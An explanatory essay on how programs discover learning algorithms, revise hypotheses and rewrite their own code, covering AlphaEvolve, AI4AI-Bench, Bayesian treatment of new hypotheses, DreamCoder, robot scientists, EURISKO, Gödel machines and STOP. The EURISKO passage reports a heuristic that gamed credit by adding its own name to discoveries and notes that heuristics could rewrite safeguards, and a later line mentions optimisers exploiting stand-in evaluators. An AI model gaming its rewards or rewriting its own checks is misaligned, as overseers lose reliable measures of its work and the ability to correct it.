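AutoML-Zero changed its programs at random, and most random changes break a program. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, some starting code and an evaluator. The system then picks earlier programs from a database and has the language models modify them. It runs the new programs, scores them and adds the best correct ones to the database. The database keeps programs of different kinds to prevent the search from narrowing to one idea too soon.

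Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports several improvements to the company's own computing. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources and had been in use for more than a year. A better way to divide a large matrix multiplication made one component of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used component of language models, by up to 32.5%, and simplified a circuit in a forthcoming Google AI chip.

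Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, so the faster training code is an unusually clear case of a system's output feeding back into its own development. The effect is small, since a 23% speedup of one component cut total training time by only 1%. That component must have taken up about a twentieth of training time, so even making it instant could save no more than that. The new code performs the same multiplication faster and doesn't change Gemini's learning rule. *AI4AI-Bench* classes such work as systems engineering and notes that the hardware limits how much it can achieve.

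AlphaEvolve has changed learning procedures too. Its white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, describes a search for faster ways to multiply matrices. People supplied an ordinary gradient-based program that looked for multiplication methods by adjusting numbers to reduce a loss. Over 15 rounds of changes, AlphaEvolve replaced the Adam optimizer with AdamW, added random noise to the updates and rewrote the loss. It also increased the number of hyperparameters from 2 to 13 and chose the range to search for each. In the tuning programs described earlier, people chose the hyperparameters and their ranges.

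The evolved programs improved on the best known methods for 14 matrix sizes. One found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. Many of the changes were standard tricks. The most specialised was a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole and half values, so that the solutions would be exact. The researchers had asked for near-whole numbers in their instructions, and the language models produced the penalty to achieve this.

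By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve in chip design, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced its general release that July in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. Researchers have also used it to write algorithms that learn to play games with hidden information. One such algorithm, VAD-CFR, adjusts how fast it discounts past experience when results fluctuate, and it beat established methods on standard test games.

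In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), one agent rewrote the code of a learned optimiser while a second revised the instructions for both agents. Starting from a deliberately simple program, the system took 100 rounds to produce optimisers that beat the best human-designed ones on three families of mathematical problems. The researchers still chose the problems, the scoring formula and the method for picking which earlier version to build on.

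### How deep the edits go

An agent that is allowed to rewrite everything may not rewrite anything important. Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, lets an agent change the network, the optimiser and the training loop, while a person writes the agent's instructions. According to *AI4AI-Bench*, the resulting edits behave like hyperparameter search.

*AI4AI-Bench*, published in August 2026, measured this more directly on ten research projects, each with its own training algorithm. An agent had four hours on one GPU to improve the algorithm and could check its progress with a quick test. The researchers then ran its code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the result with an evaluator that the agent could not use. A score of 0.1 meant that the agent had matched the original algorithm, and 1.0 was the maximum.

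Six systems, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, made 290 attempts at various levels of reasoning effort. Their average score was 0.166, and the best, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the result was worse than the original. The scale is severe, though. On one task, a score of 1.0 would require predicting every word of a text with certainty, which no model could do.

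A separate language model sorted the edits by what they changed. Of 263 submissions with a classifiable change, 141 (54%) left the way the model learned alone. They altered the length of training, the hyperparameters, the choice of which saved model to keep or the number of trainable weights. The other 122 changed at least one part of the learning procedure: 87 changed the loss, 66 added a new source of feedback, 21 changed the data, and some replaced the update rule. (Many submissions made several kinds of change.)

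The submissions that changed the learning procedure averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Part of the gap came from one task on which a single idea worked extremely well, but without that task the averages were still 0.182 and 0.128. Stronger systems made these changes more often, so the gap doesn't show how much the changes themselves helped. From the lowest reasoning effort setting to the highest, the share of submissions with these changes rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

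In the task that produced the very successful idea, a language model had to learn to solve puzzles by reinforcement learning. Several agents instead generated puzzles, worked out the best move at each step and trained the model to imitate those moves. The share of puzzles solved rose from 17% to 100%. In another task, which involved removing weights from a network in a single pass, an agent added two stages of training and cut the perplexity from 53.4 to about 13. These agents went well beyond adjusting a number and changed the kind of learning problem they were solving, but they used known methods to do it. One agent on the puzzle task used DAgger, an imitation technique from 2011.

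### What a larger space can contain

Even when a program discovers the learning rule, people design the search that finds it. They choose the training games, the operations a program can use and the evaluator. Gaspard's outer loop used Adam, a hand-designed rule, to train the network that was meant to replace such rules. These choices affect how well the learned rule generalises. *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites work in which building symmetries into a rule, or generating training environments automatically, made learned rules work better in new settings. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a severe lack of comparisons between the kinds of search, which makes it hard to know which to prefer.

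One reply is that a designer who provides a programming language has not listed the programs that someone could write in it. Suppose the compound program can write its own rules by joining comparisons such as "x > 400" with "and" or "or", instead of choosing from a menu. It can write "x > 400 and x < 451" even if the chemist has never thought of a band. Similarly, Lion's formula and the predictions that DiscoRL's agents learned to make were in their search spaces, although nobody had listed them.

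But the search still has to find the useful programs. With 1,000 possible numbers and two directions of comparison, there are 2,000 simple rules, about 8 million ways to join two of them and more than 100 trillion ways to join four. A search therefore depends heavily on where it starts and which changes it tries first. AutoML-Zero started from empty programs and mostly reinvented known methods, while the search that began with AdamW found Lion. Co-Reyes and colleagues likewise rediscovered an old method when they started from scratch and found new variants when they started from DQN. DiscoRL did start from random weights, but it had billions of steps of experience and a framework in which agents already learned by moving towards targets.

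Language models are trained on much of what people have written about algorithms, which steers them towards programs that work and probably also towards programs that people already know. When Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Some of the known solutions may already have been the best possible, so the 75% may overstate any tendency to repeat old ideas. The 20% shows that a search guided by human knowledge can go beyond it, at least when an evaluator can reliably identify a better answer.

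## Choosing among hypotheses and inventing new ones

A program that writes its own rules for predicting toxicity can produce one that nobody listed, such as "x > 400 and x < 451", where x is a compound's rank by fat solubility. But every rule it writes is still about x. If toxicity also depends on something x doesn't capture, the program needs a new measurement or a new concept.

People use "revising a hypothesis" for three acts. *Updating* shifts belief among hypotheses the learner already has, as when a safe result for compound 500 rules out every cut-off below 500. *Switching* replaces the learner's class of hypotheses with another from a list, as when intervals do better than cut-offs in validation. *Inventing* adds a hypothesis or concept that the learner could not express before. Whether tuning is a small version of self-revision depends largely on whether inventing differs in kind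 from updating and switching.

### Why a zero prior stays at zero

The standard account of updating is Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of H before the evidence. P(E | H) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if H is true. If the prior is zero, the probability of H stays zero whatever the evidence.

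Suppose again that only compounds 401 to 450 are toxic. The program gives equal probability to each of the 1,001 cut-offs and none to bands, and it assumes that each test has a 5% chance of error. The chemist tests compound 425 ten times and gets ten toxic results, then tests compound 500 ten times and gets ten safe ones. At least ten of these results must be errors under any cut-off, but none are errors under the band. The results are therefore 19^10, or about six trillion, times more likely under the band than under the best cut-off, yet the program still gives the band a probability of zero.

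Switching would have solved this. If the program had assigned half its initial probability to cut-offs and split the other half evenly among the 499,500 bands that aren't cut-offs, each band would have started at about one in a million. After the 20 results, almost all the probability would be on the toxic compounds forming a band that includes 425 but not 500. This supports Baxter's point that changing class can be ordinary learning in a larger set of hypotheses, provided that someone has already supplied that set.

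A hypothesis can also have a zero prior without anyone meaning to exclude it. If a learner spreads its belief evenly over every possible share of black ravens, from 0 to 1, then any single value, including exactly 1, has probability zero. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that even after seeing a million black ravens, the learner would still give "all ravens are black" zero probability. One fix is to put half of the prior on that hypothesis and spread the rest evenly, which raises its probability to (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n black ravens, or about 99% after 100. But someone must choose which values get a positive probability, since there are too many real numbers between 0 and 1 for all of them to have one.

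### The last round with the compounds

Now suppose a compound is toxic only if it ranks above 400 and liver enzymes turn it into a reactive product. Half the compounds above 400 react this way, in no particular order, so 300 of the 1,000 are toxic. Nobody has measured the reaction.

The rule "none toxic" misclassifies 300 of the 1,000 compounds, and the best cut-off or band does little better. A program that can join comparisons with "and" and "or" could build a rule that fits all 1,000, but that rule would have to pick out the scattered toxic compounds almost one at a time, so it would be useless for compounds the laboratory hasn't tested.

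The chemist can tell whether a variable is missing or the tests are unreliable by repeating tests on the same compounds. With 60 tests, she can test 20 compounds three times each, and about 12 of them will rank above 400. If each test above 400 were a coin flip, a compound's three results would match a quarter of the time, and the chance that all 12 compounds had matching results would be about one in 17 million. If a hidden property decides the outcome, repeated tests of one compound will agree, while its neighbours on the scale may give the opposite result. That pattern is strong evidence of a stable difference between compounds, but it doesn't identify the difference.

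The chemist looks at what the toxic compounds have in common, suspects a reaction involving liver enzymes, and devises a test for it. Once the program has this second measurement, "above 400 and reactive" fits every result. The program could have repeated the tests and flagged the problem itself, but the idea of a liver reaction came from chemistry that was not in its data.

### Leaving room for hypotheses nobody has thought of

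In a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in *G.A. Barnard* (2015), George Barnard objected that probabilities add up to one only over a complete list of hypotheses, which nobody ever has. Leonard Savage replied that anyone can complete the list with a *catch-all* hypothesis, "something else". His example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Asking for a melting point leaves out the possibilities that californium turns straight into gas or softens gradually like glass.

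Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny lands heads, given "something else". Nobody can say, so the catch-all hypothesis has no definite likelihood to put into Bayes' rule. Dennis Lindley said he would add a brilliant new hypothesis when somebody proposed one. Maurice Bartlett answered that its prior would then be zero one day and non-zero the next. Lindley said he had reserved a small probability ε for other hypotheses, and Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to 1.

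According to *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016), the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 giving the catch-all no numerical prior. In *Vindication*, a reply to the philosopher Paul Teller, Shimony restates his central principle as the "tempering condition", under which a seriously proposed hypothesis should get a high enough prior to have a chance of acceptance by the end of an investigation.

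Teller had objected that "seriously proposed" was vague and that, however one defines it, only experience can show whether serious proposals are more likely than others to be near the truth. Shimony conceded that experience must help decide which proposals are serious, and suggested counting a proposal as serious if it arises in circumstances that have produced good hypotheses before. He still thought a practical argument was necessary, because no finite record proves that such circumstances will keep producing good hypotheses. He argued that refusing to favour serious proposals would gain nothing and might prevent people from learning about the world. Teller's worry is more pressing for programs that generate hypotheses in bulk. A million competing hypotheses cannot have an average prior probability above one in a million, so these programs need some way to choose which ones deserve a fair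 chance.

John Earman described in 1992 how a new theory could be "shaven off" the catch-all, taking some of its probability and leaving the probabilities of older theories unchanged. He was not satisfied with this because later theories would get less and less probability. If the catch-all starts at 10% and each new theory takes half of what remains, the tenth theory starts at about 0.01%. Earman also doubted that shaving off could describe scientific revolutions, in which the space of possible theories changes.

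Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid the shrinking reserve by following Shimony and leaving the catch-all's probability unspecified. In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She expects 1% of dishes to be infected if the kitchen follows the safety rules and 20% if it doesn't. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ for a careless one. With equal priors, she therefore favours the careless kitchen by more than three million to one. Then it occurs to her that the test strips could be contaminated, which would make five positive results certain. If she gives the three hypotheses equal priors after seeing the results, contamination is 3,125 times more probable than a careless kitchen.

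Their rule for adding a hypothesis keeps the ratios among the old ones fixed:

P_new(H_i) = (1 − q) P_old(H_i),

where q is the probability of the new hypothesis given all the evidence so far. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) describes the same property in the comparison of statistical models. But the property holds only for the hypotheses exactly as the inspector listed them. "Careless kitchen, good strips" stays three million times more probable than "careful kitchen, good strips". If the strips are bad, however, the results reveal nothing about the kitchen, so her odds that the kitchen is careless fall from three million to one to nearly even. Adding one hypothesis has overturned her answer to the original question.

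Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their inspector's beliefs are conditional on the truth being among the hypotheses on her list. Their model does not cover the decision to look for a new hypothesis, but they suggest that the cue could be evidence that is very improbable under every hypothesis on the list. A program could easily check for this. In the band example, the 20 results had a probability of about 6 in 100 trillion under the best cut-off, compared with 36% under the band.

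Economists have a parallel theory. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) starts from the acts a person thinks possible and the consequences she can imagine. A *state* of the world specifies which consequence follows from each act, so two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9, while discovering a third act instead raises it to 2³ = 8. For Columbus, a new continent was a new consequence, while nuclear fission was a new way to produce familiar consequences, namely electricity and explosions.

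People can also discover a link they had thought impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without knowing that the mosquitoes breeding in the water carried yellow fever. In each case, every old state loses the same fraction of its probability, and the newly possible states receive the total. This is the reverse of ordinary Bayesian updating, in which evidence removes possibilities and scales up the rest. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about consistent choice, but those assumptions don't determine how much probability the new states should get.

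*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and De Heide, 2021) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method for accepting new hypotheses loses a classical guarantee that a Bayesian learner's predictions will converge to those of the true hypothesis. The guarantee can fail if people keep proposing hypotheses made to fit the data already seen. After ten coin tosses, for example, somebody can propose that this exact sequence was bound to happen, which makes the results 1,024 times more likely than a fair coin does. More tosses will probably refute that hypothesis, but somebody can then propose another. Sterkenburg and De Heide restore a version of the guarantee by giving new hypotheses no credit for fitting old data, but this would also stop the food inspector from counting her five positive tests in favour of contamination.

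### A language that already contains every hypothesis

Some theorists reply that a good enough learner never needs to invent anything. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that considers every computable hypothesis at once. In the version that Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out first, it predicts a sequence x of 0s and 1s with the weighted mixture

ξ(x) = Σ_i w(i) μ_i(x),

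where μ_i is the probability that hypothesis i gives the sequence and w(i) is that hypothesis's weight. All the weights are positive, so no computable hypothesis has a zero prior. The weights also limit the cost of ignorance. Scored by −log₂ of the probability given to what actually happens, the mixture never does worse than hypothesis i by more than −log₂ w(i) in total. A hypothesis with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ thus has an advantage of at most 100 bits, however long the sequence.

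In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) concludes that Solomonoff's approach avoids both the zero-prior problem and the problem of old evidence. On this view, the learner's hypotheses included "above 400 and reactive" from the start, so what people call inventing a hypothesis is searching among those the learner already has.

But no program can be this predictor. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an argument for this in 1963, which Sterkenburg reduces to a few lines. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing the outcome to which it gives a probability of 50% or less. A computer can generate this sequence because it can run the predictor, yet the predictor never learns the pattern and loses at least one bit at every step. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) applies this result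 to real learners and concludes that every computable prior gives zero probability to some computable hypothesis, and that computable approximations of Solomonoff's prior lose its guarantee of convergence.

Search can also take too much computation. If the shortest program for a rule is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ programs of that length, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need 40 trillion years. If the language already had a word for the central concept, so that the rule took only 30 bits, the same computer would need about a second. A new concept can therefore determine whether a limited reasoner's search succeeds. *Don't choose theories* (2017) makes the related point that old evidence would pose no problem for reasoners without limits.

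There is also no single universal language. Any such language can imitate another by using an interpreter, so the length of a hypothesis changes by at most the length of the interpreter. That difference doesn't matter in the very long run, but if the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, a hypothesis that is short in one language may start with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less weight in the other. The designer therefore introduces a bias by choosing the language, and Sterkenburg accordingly questions whether Solomonoff's approach justifies Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses.

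The compound example shows another limit, which even infinite computing power wouldn't remove. A learner given only ranks and test results can hypothesize that a hidden property exists, but it can't determine which untested compounds have it. To find out, someone must collect a new kind of data.

### Programs that extend their own vocabulary

BACON, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s, built new quantities out of measured ones. If two quantities rose together, it computed their ratio, and if one rose as the other fell, it computed their product. When a quantity stayed constant, BACON reported a law. The table shows how these rules lead to Kepler's third law, where D is a planet's distance from the Sun relative to the Earth's and P is its orbital period in years.

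| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program BACON tries D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is constant. BACON needed only three steps because people had already picked out the two relevant measurements, an advantage Kepler did not have.

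A later version of BACON came closer to what the chemist did. It received the electric currents for different pairings of batteries and wires, but no measurements of the wires themselves. It gave each wire a number based on its current with one battery, then found that the same numbers explained the currents with other batteries, and so rediscovered conductance. A program could likewise give each compound a hidden "reactivity" value based on one toxicity test. These values would only restate the test results unless they also predicted something else, such as toxicity in another species.

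Compositional kernel search, which David Duvenaud, James Lloyd and colleagues published in 2013, builds new statistical models by combining simple *kernels*, functions that specify which inputs should have similar outputs. The models are Gaussian processes, which Bayesian optimisation also often uses. The program starts with a few kernels for patterns such as smooth curves, straight lines and repeating cycles. At each step, it tries adding or multiplying in another kernel and keeps the combination that best fits the data after a penalty for complexity. In measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii, it found a long-term trend, a yearly cycle and shorter irregular variations.

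People had supplied the kernels that made up that combination, though nobody had listed the combination itself. None of the original kernels could describe a series whose behaviour changed abruptly on a certain date. In a 2014 version, the researchers added an operation for such changes by hand.

DreamCoder, from Kevin Ellis and colleagues, adds operations to its own programming language. In its "wake" phase, it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks. In one "sleep" phase, it looks for fragments that recur in the solutions and stores them as functions in a library. In another, it trains a neural network on solved tasks and on tasks it has made up, to guide later searches. It then repeats the cycle with the expanded language.

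Adding a reusable fragment to the language can shrink the search enormously. Suppose the language has 20 operations and the solution to a task takes 12 steps, made up of the same four-step fragment used three times. There are about 4 × 10¹⁵ programs of that length. With the fragment as a 21st operation, the solution takes three steps, and there are only 9,261 candidates. On list problems, DreamCoder built functions on top of earlier functions until it could sort numbers with a short program. Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search for the same program in the starting language would take more than 10⁷² years. They also gave DreamCoder 60 physical laws to rediscover from data, starting from general operations on lists and numbers. The system first built up the vocabulary of vector algebra, then used that vocabulary to express most of the laws.

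DreamCoder could find the sorting program only after its library grew, although everything in that library can be written out in the starting language and so, by the universal-language argument, DreamCoder has invented nothing.

### The vocabulary gap and the verifier gap

Cao and Yang give a formal version of their standard for a new concept, which must repay its cost and bring new problems within reach. Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to task f that a system can find within a search budget B, and let it be infinite if the system finds none. Adding a concept π changes the language, and so changes L(f) to L′(f). The concept is *generative* for a family of tasks F if it meets two conditions:

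cost(π) + Σ_f L′(f) < Σ_f L(f), and

L(f) is infinite but L′(f) is finite for some tasks in F.

Here cost(π) is the length of the concept's own description.

As written, the two conditions don't fit together well. If any task was unsolvable before, the right-hand sum is infinite. The first condition then holds automatically when every task becomes solvable, and fails if even one remains unsolvable, however useful the concept. Limiting the first condition to tasks that are solvable both before and after would fix this.

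The definition explains why an unmeasured reactivity helps little with a single test. Specifying which 300 of the 600 compounds above rank 400 are toxic takes about 595 bits, and specifying which are "reactive" takes just as many. But if the same property governed five toxicity tests, one 595-bit list could replace five, saving about 2,400 bits.

Cao and Yang use the term *vocabulary gap* for the difficulty of inventing such concepts and making them stable enough to reuse. They imagine showing five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model that has never seen mathematics, and ask whether it would form the concept of number. They say no current system would, but this is an argument, not an experimental result.

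The *verifier gap* is the difficulty of judging which new concepts to keep. Sometimes the test is clear but slow, as with a drug that needs years of trials. In harder cases, the present evaluator can't measure a concept's value at all, because it lies in questions nobody can yet ask. Cao and Yang give the examples of entropy and the gene, whose value became clear through later theories and experiments. They suggest using easily computed stand-ins for the missing test, such as how much a concept shortens the description of known data, and correcting these whenever real results arrive. A program that optimises the stand-in too hard will learn to exploit it, as happened with some rules in EURISKO, a discovery program from around 1980.

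One ranking orders systems by how much they can change their own concepts and standards of judgement. It places AlphaEvolve below DreamCoder, because AlphaEvolve searches with a fixed language and evaluator while DreamCoder adds to its language. The top level, for systems that revise both their concepts and their standards, is empty as of July 2026. It isn't always easy to tell how much credit a program deserves for a new concept. EURISKO's predecessor, AM, seemed to discover mathematical concepts by changing small programs. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, later concluded that much of its success came from the programming language, in which small changes often happened to produce meaningful mathematics.

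### Hypotheses tested in the laboratory

Ross King and colleagues reported in 2009 that the robot scientist Adam had formed hypotheses about yeast and collected new data to test them, using laboratory robots. Adam worked on "orphan" enzymes, which biologists believed were present in yeast although nobody knew which genes produced them. It had a logical model of yeast metabolism and a database of genes from other organisms. If a gene in another organism produced the missing enzyme, Adam looked for a similar gene in yeast and proposed that it produced the enzyme there.

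To test a hypothesis, Adam compared the growth of yeast lacking the gene with that of normal yeast, adding substances that should affect the two differently if the hypothesis was right. It could start more than a thousand such experiments a day. A 2004 forerunner used active learning to choose experiments, weighing their expected information against their cost. It spent about a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment would have, and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

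Adam tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes, and its experiments supported 12 for which it had no previous evidence. The researchers then confirmed its conclusion about one of the enzymes by running their own biochemical tests on three genes that Adam had linked to it. A literature search found strong evidence, missing from Adam's database, for six of the 20 hypotheses. It also found one probable error. The six were a useful check on the method, though they were not new discoveries. All 20 hypotheses had the same form, "gene G produces enzyme E", which people had built into the program.

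Language models let a program propose hypotheses in ordinary prose, so nobody has to fix their form in advance. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, uses several agents to propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. A scientist sets the goal, and people run the experiments. Several existing drugs that it suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia inhibited cancer cells in laboratory tests, but these tests don't show whether the drugs help patients.

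The co-scientist's most widely reported success was explaining how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Researchers at Imperial College London had found, but not yet published, that the pieces do this by picking up tails from different viruses. Given the question, the co-scientist ranked that explanation first after two days. However, it had also received a 2023 paper by the same group that already described the DNA taking tails from viruses. The remaining step was to infer that different tails would let the DNA enter different species, which was useful but a smaller step than early accounts suggested.

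Robin, a system that the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse described in May 2025, used experimental results to choose its next hypothesis. It looked for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Drawing on the literature, it proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and it suggested drugs to test. People tested the drugs on cells in a dish, and Robin analysed the data. One type of drug worked, so Robin proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity and a second round of drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma. Robin's work did not include a trial in patients.

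A successor called Kosmos, released in November 2025, shows that such systems are weakest at interpreting and combining results. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from its reports and judged 79% accurate. The figure was 86% for statements based on data analysis but only 58% for those that interpreted results or combined them into a larger claim. A new concept would have to prove useful in interpretation, which is also the hardest step to check automatically.

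The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, does research on machine learning, so it can run its experiments without a laboratory. When Joeran Beel and colleagues evaluated the first version in 2025, five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and it described well-known techniques as new. Sakana submitted three papers written by the second version to a workshop at a leading conference, with the organisers' consent. One, which reported that a proposed training method had not helped, got scores high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned.

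These trials used models from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence of the error rates of current ones. But in July 2026, Chen and colleagues reviewed 139 papers on automated research and found that such systems still write fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit. They divide the problem of setting research directions into deciding what is worth checking and then checking the results. Better evaluators would help only with checking results.

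### Revising the learner as well as the hypothesis

A program can study learning without changing how it learns. The AI Scientist's paper tested a hypothesis about neural networks, but no result would have changed the system's own weights or harness. Like Adam's hypotheses about yeast, this one was about the world. Population-based training, by contrast, changes a network's learning rate without forming any hypothesis about the subject of the network's training data.

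The chemist's discovery can do both. "Liver enzymes make some of these compounds toxic" is a hypothesis about the compounds. If the program requests the enzyme test for every new compound from then on, the discovery also changes the program's hypothesis class, because the program can now consider rules that include reactivity. The program would change its learning procedure more deeply if it concluded that it should have looked for a missing variable sooner, and began to repeat tests whenever neighbouring compounds gave conflicting results.

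Chen and colleagues cite research on "scientific amnesia", in which automated systems get better results from one research campaign to the next without accumulating any knowledge of method. Such a system would not get faster at finding hidden variables.

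## Programs that rewrite their own code

A research system could carry lessons about method from one project to the next if it could rewrite the part of itself that plans research. Douglas Lenat tried to build such a program in the late 1970s. His earlier mathematics program, AM, relied on a fixed set of *heuristics*, or rules of thumb. After a while it made few new discoveries, and Lenat concluded that new concepts needed new heuristics.

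### EURISKO

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, stored its heuristics in the same format as the concepts they worked on. Each heuristic was a record of when it applied, what it did and how much it was worth. A heuristic that modified concepts could therefore modify other heuristics, or itself. For example, a heuristic for narrowing concepts that were only occasionally useful could produce a narrower version of another heuristic.

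EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships within a budget. After simulating many battles, the program settled on a large fleet of slow, heavily armoured ships. Lenat won the American national tournament with this fleet in 1981, and won again in 1982 with a new EURISKO design after the organisers changed the rules. But Lenat reviewed the program's results each morning and discarded the ideas he thought were poor. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%.

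EURISKO also had trouble assigning credit to its heuristics. A heuristic's worth rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery, and one new heuristic soon had almost the highest worth possible. Lenat found that it did nothing except add its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something good. Heuristics could rewrite any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard against this, so Lenat added a small core of code that the program could not modify.

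### The Gödel machine

In *Goedel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves.

The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function u, which scores outcomes. As *2006* (2007) explains, part of the machine works systematically through pairs of programs and proofs. A program in such a pair may overwrite any of the machine's code, including the proof searcher itself. The machine runs it as soon as it has a proof that

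E[u | switch now] > E[u | carry on as before].

E is the expected value, given the axioms. Carrying on as before includes searching for other rewrites, so the proof also shows that waiting for a better one isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber's "global optimality" theorem depends on this. According to *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, if the machine has no provably useful way to rewrite itself, humans won't find one either. But this covers only rewrites whose value follows from the axioms. People adopt many changes they can't prove useful, and some of them work.

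Suppose the compound program looks for the toxic cut-off by testing compounds 1, 2, 3 and so on, which could take 1,000 tests. Given axioms that the tests make no mistakes and that the true rule is a cut-off, the program can prove that binary search needs at most ten tests. Now suppose another rewrite would make the program repeat tests whenever neighbouring compounds give conflicting results. With a limit of 60 tests, this helps if hidden properties are common and wastes tests if they are rare. Without an axiom about how common they are, there may be no proof either way.

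Finding a proof, like searching through every possible hypothesis, can also take far too long. The proof searcher can use a form of *universal search*, which runs every possible program in parallel and gives shorter programs more time. A 100-bit program then takes about 10³⁰ times as long as it would by itself. The method is still technically optimal because that factor stays constant as the problems get larger. A Gödel machine could in principle prove that a faster searcher is better and switch to it, but it has to find that first proof with the slow searcher.

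Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give a practical example of the missing axioms. Whether an extra testing tool helps an agent that writes code depends on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained. A tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. Better theorem provers wouldn't help, because nobody can write down axioms that predict how a language model will react to a new tool. Yu and colleagues write that a Gödel machine was not feasible until powerful language-model agents arrived, and the systems built with those agents replaced the proof with a test.

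### Testing instead of proving

In these newer systems, an agent proposes a change to its code, an evaluator scores the changed version on a set of tasks, and the system applies a rule to keep or discard that version. Ren and colleagues describe an early example, Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own program as it runs. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes another early system, SICA, in which the best agent so far makes the next edit.

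A test gives weaker assurance than a proof. If an agent solves about half of 60 tasks, a rewrite that makes no difference to its ability will score higher nearly half the time by chance. A test also covers only the tasks in it, whereas a Gödel machine's proof would cover the machine's whole expected future.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built one of the first such systems on a large language model. Their *improver* is a short program that takes a piece of code s, a scoring function u and a language model L, and returns better code:

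s′ = I(u, s, L).

The first improver simply asks the model for several improved versions and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a piece of code, it can take its own text as input. For this it needs a score for improvers, and Zelikman and colleagues used the average result of applying the improver to a set D of ordinary tasks:

û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)).

Each round then computes I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L). The old improver writes the new one, which takes over in the next round.

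The training task was to predict the labels of ten-bit strings. Each label depended on whether a hidden subset of the bits contained an odd or even number of 1s, and some labels were wrong. With GPT-4, the average score over five runs rose during one to three rounds of self-improvement. The model generated search strategies such as keeping several good solutions at once or taking bigger risks early in the search. Some resembled methods that researchers published only after the model's training data ended.

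Zelikman and colleagues then tried one of the better improvers, from the fourth round, on five tasks it had not been developed for.

| Task | First improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between strings on a grid | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network to cut the most links | 58.7% | 74.2% |
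| The bit-string task without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |

So the improver had become better at improving code beyond the training task. It is less clear whether it had also become better at improving itself. As Zelikman and colleagues note, û measures that only indirectly, and an improver that does well on ordinary tasks may still be worse at rewriting its own code.

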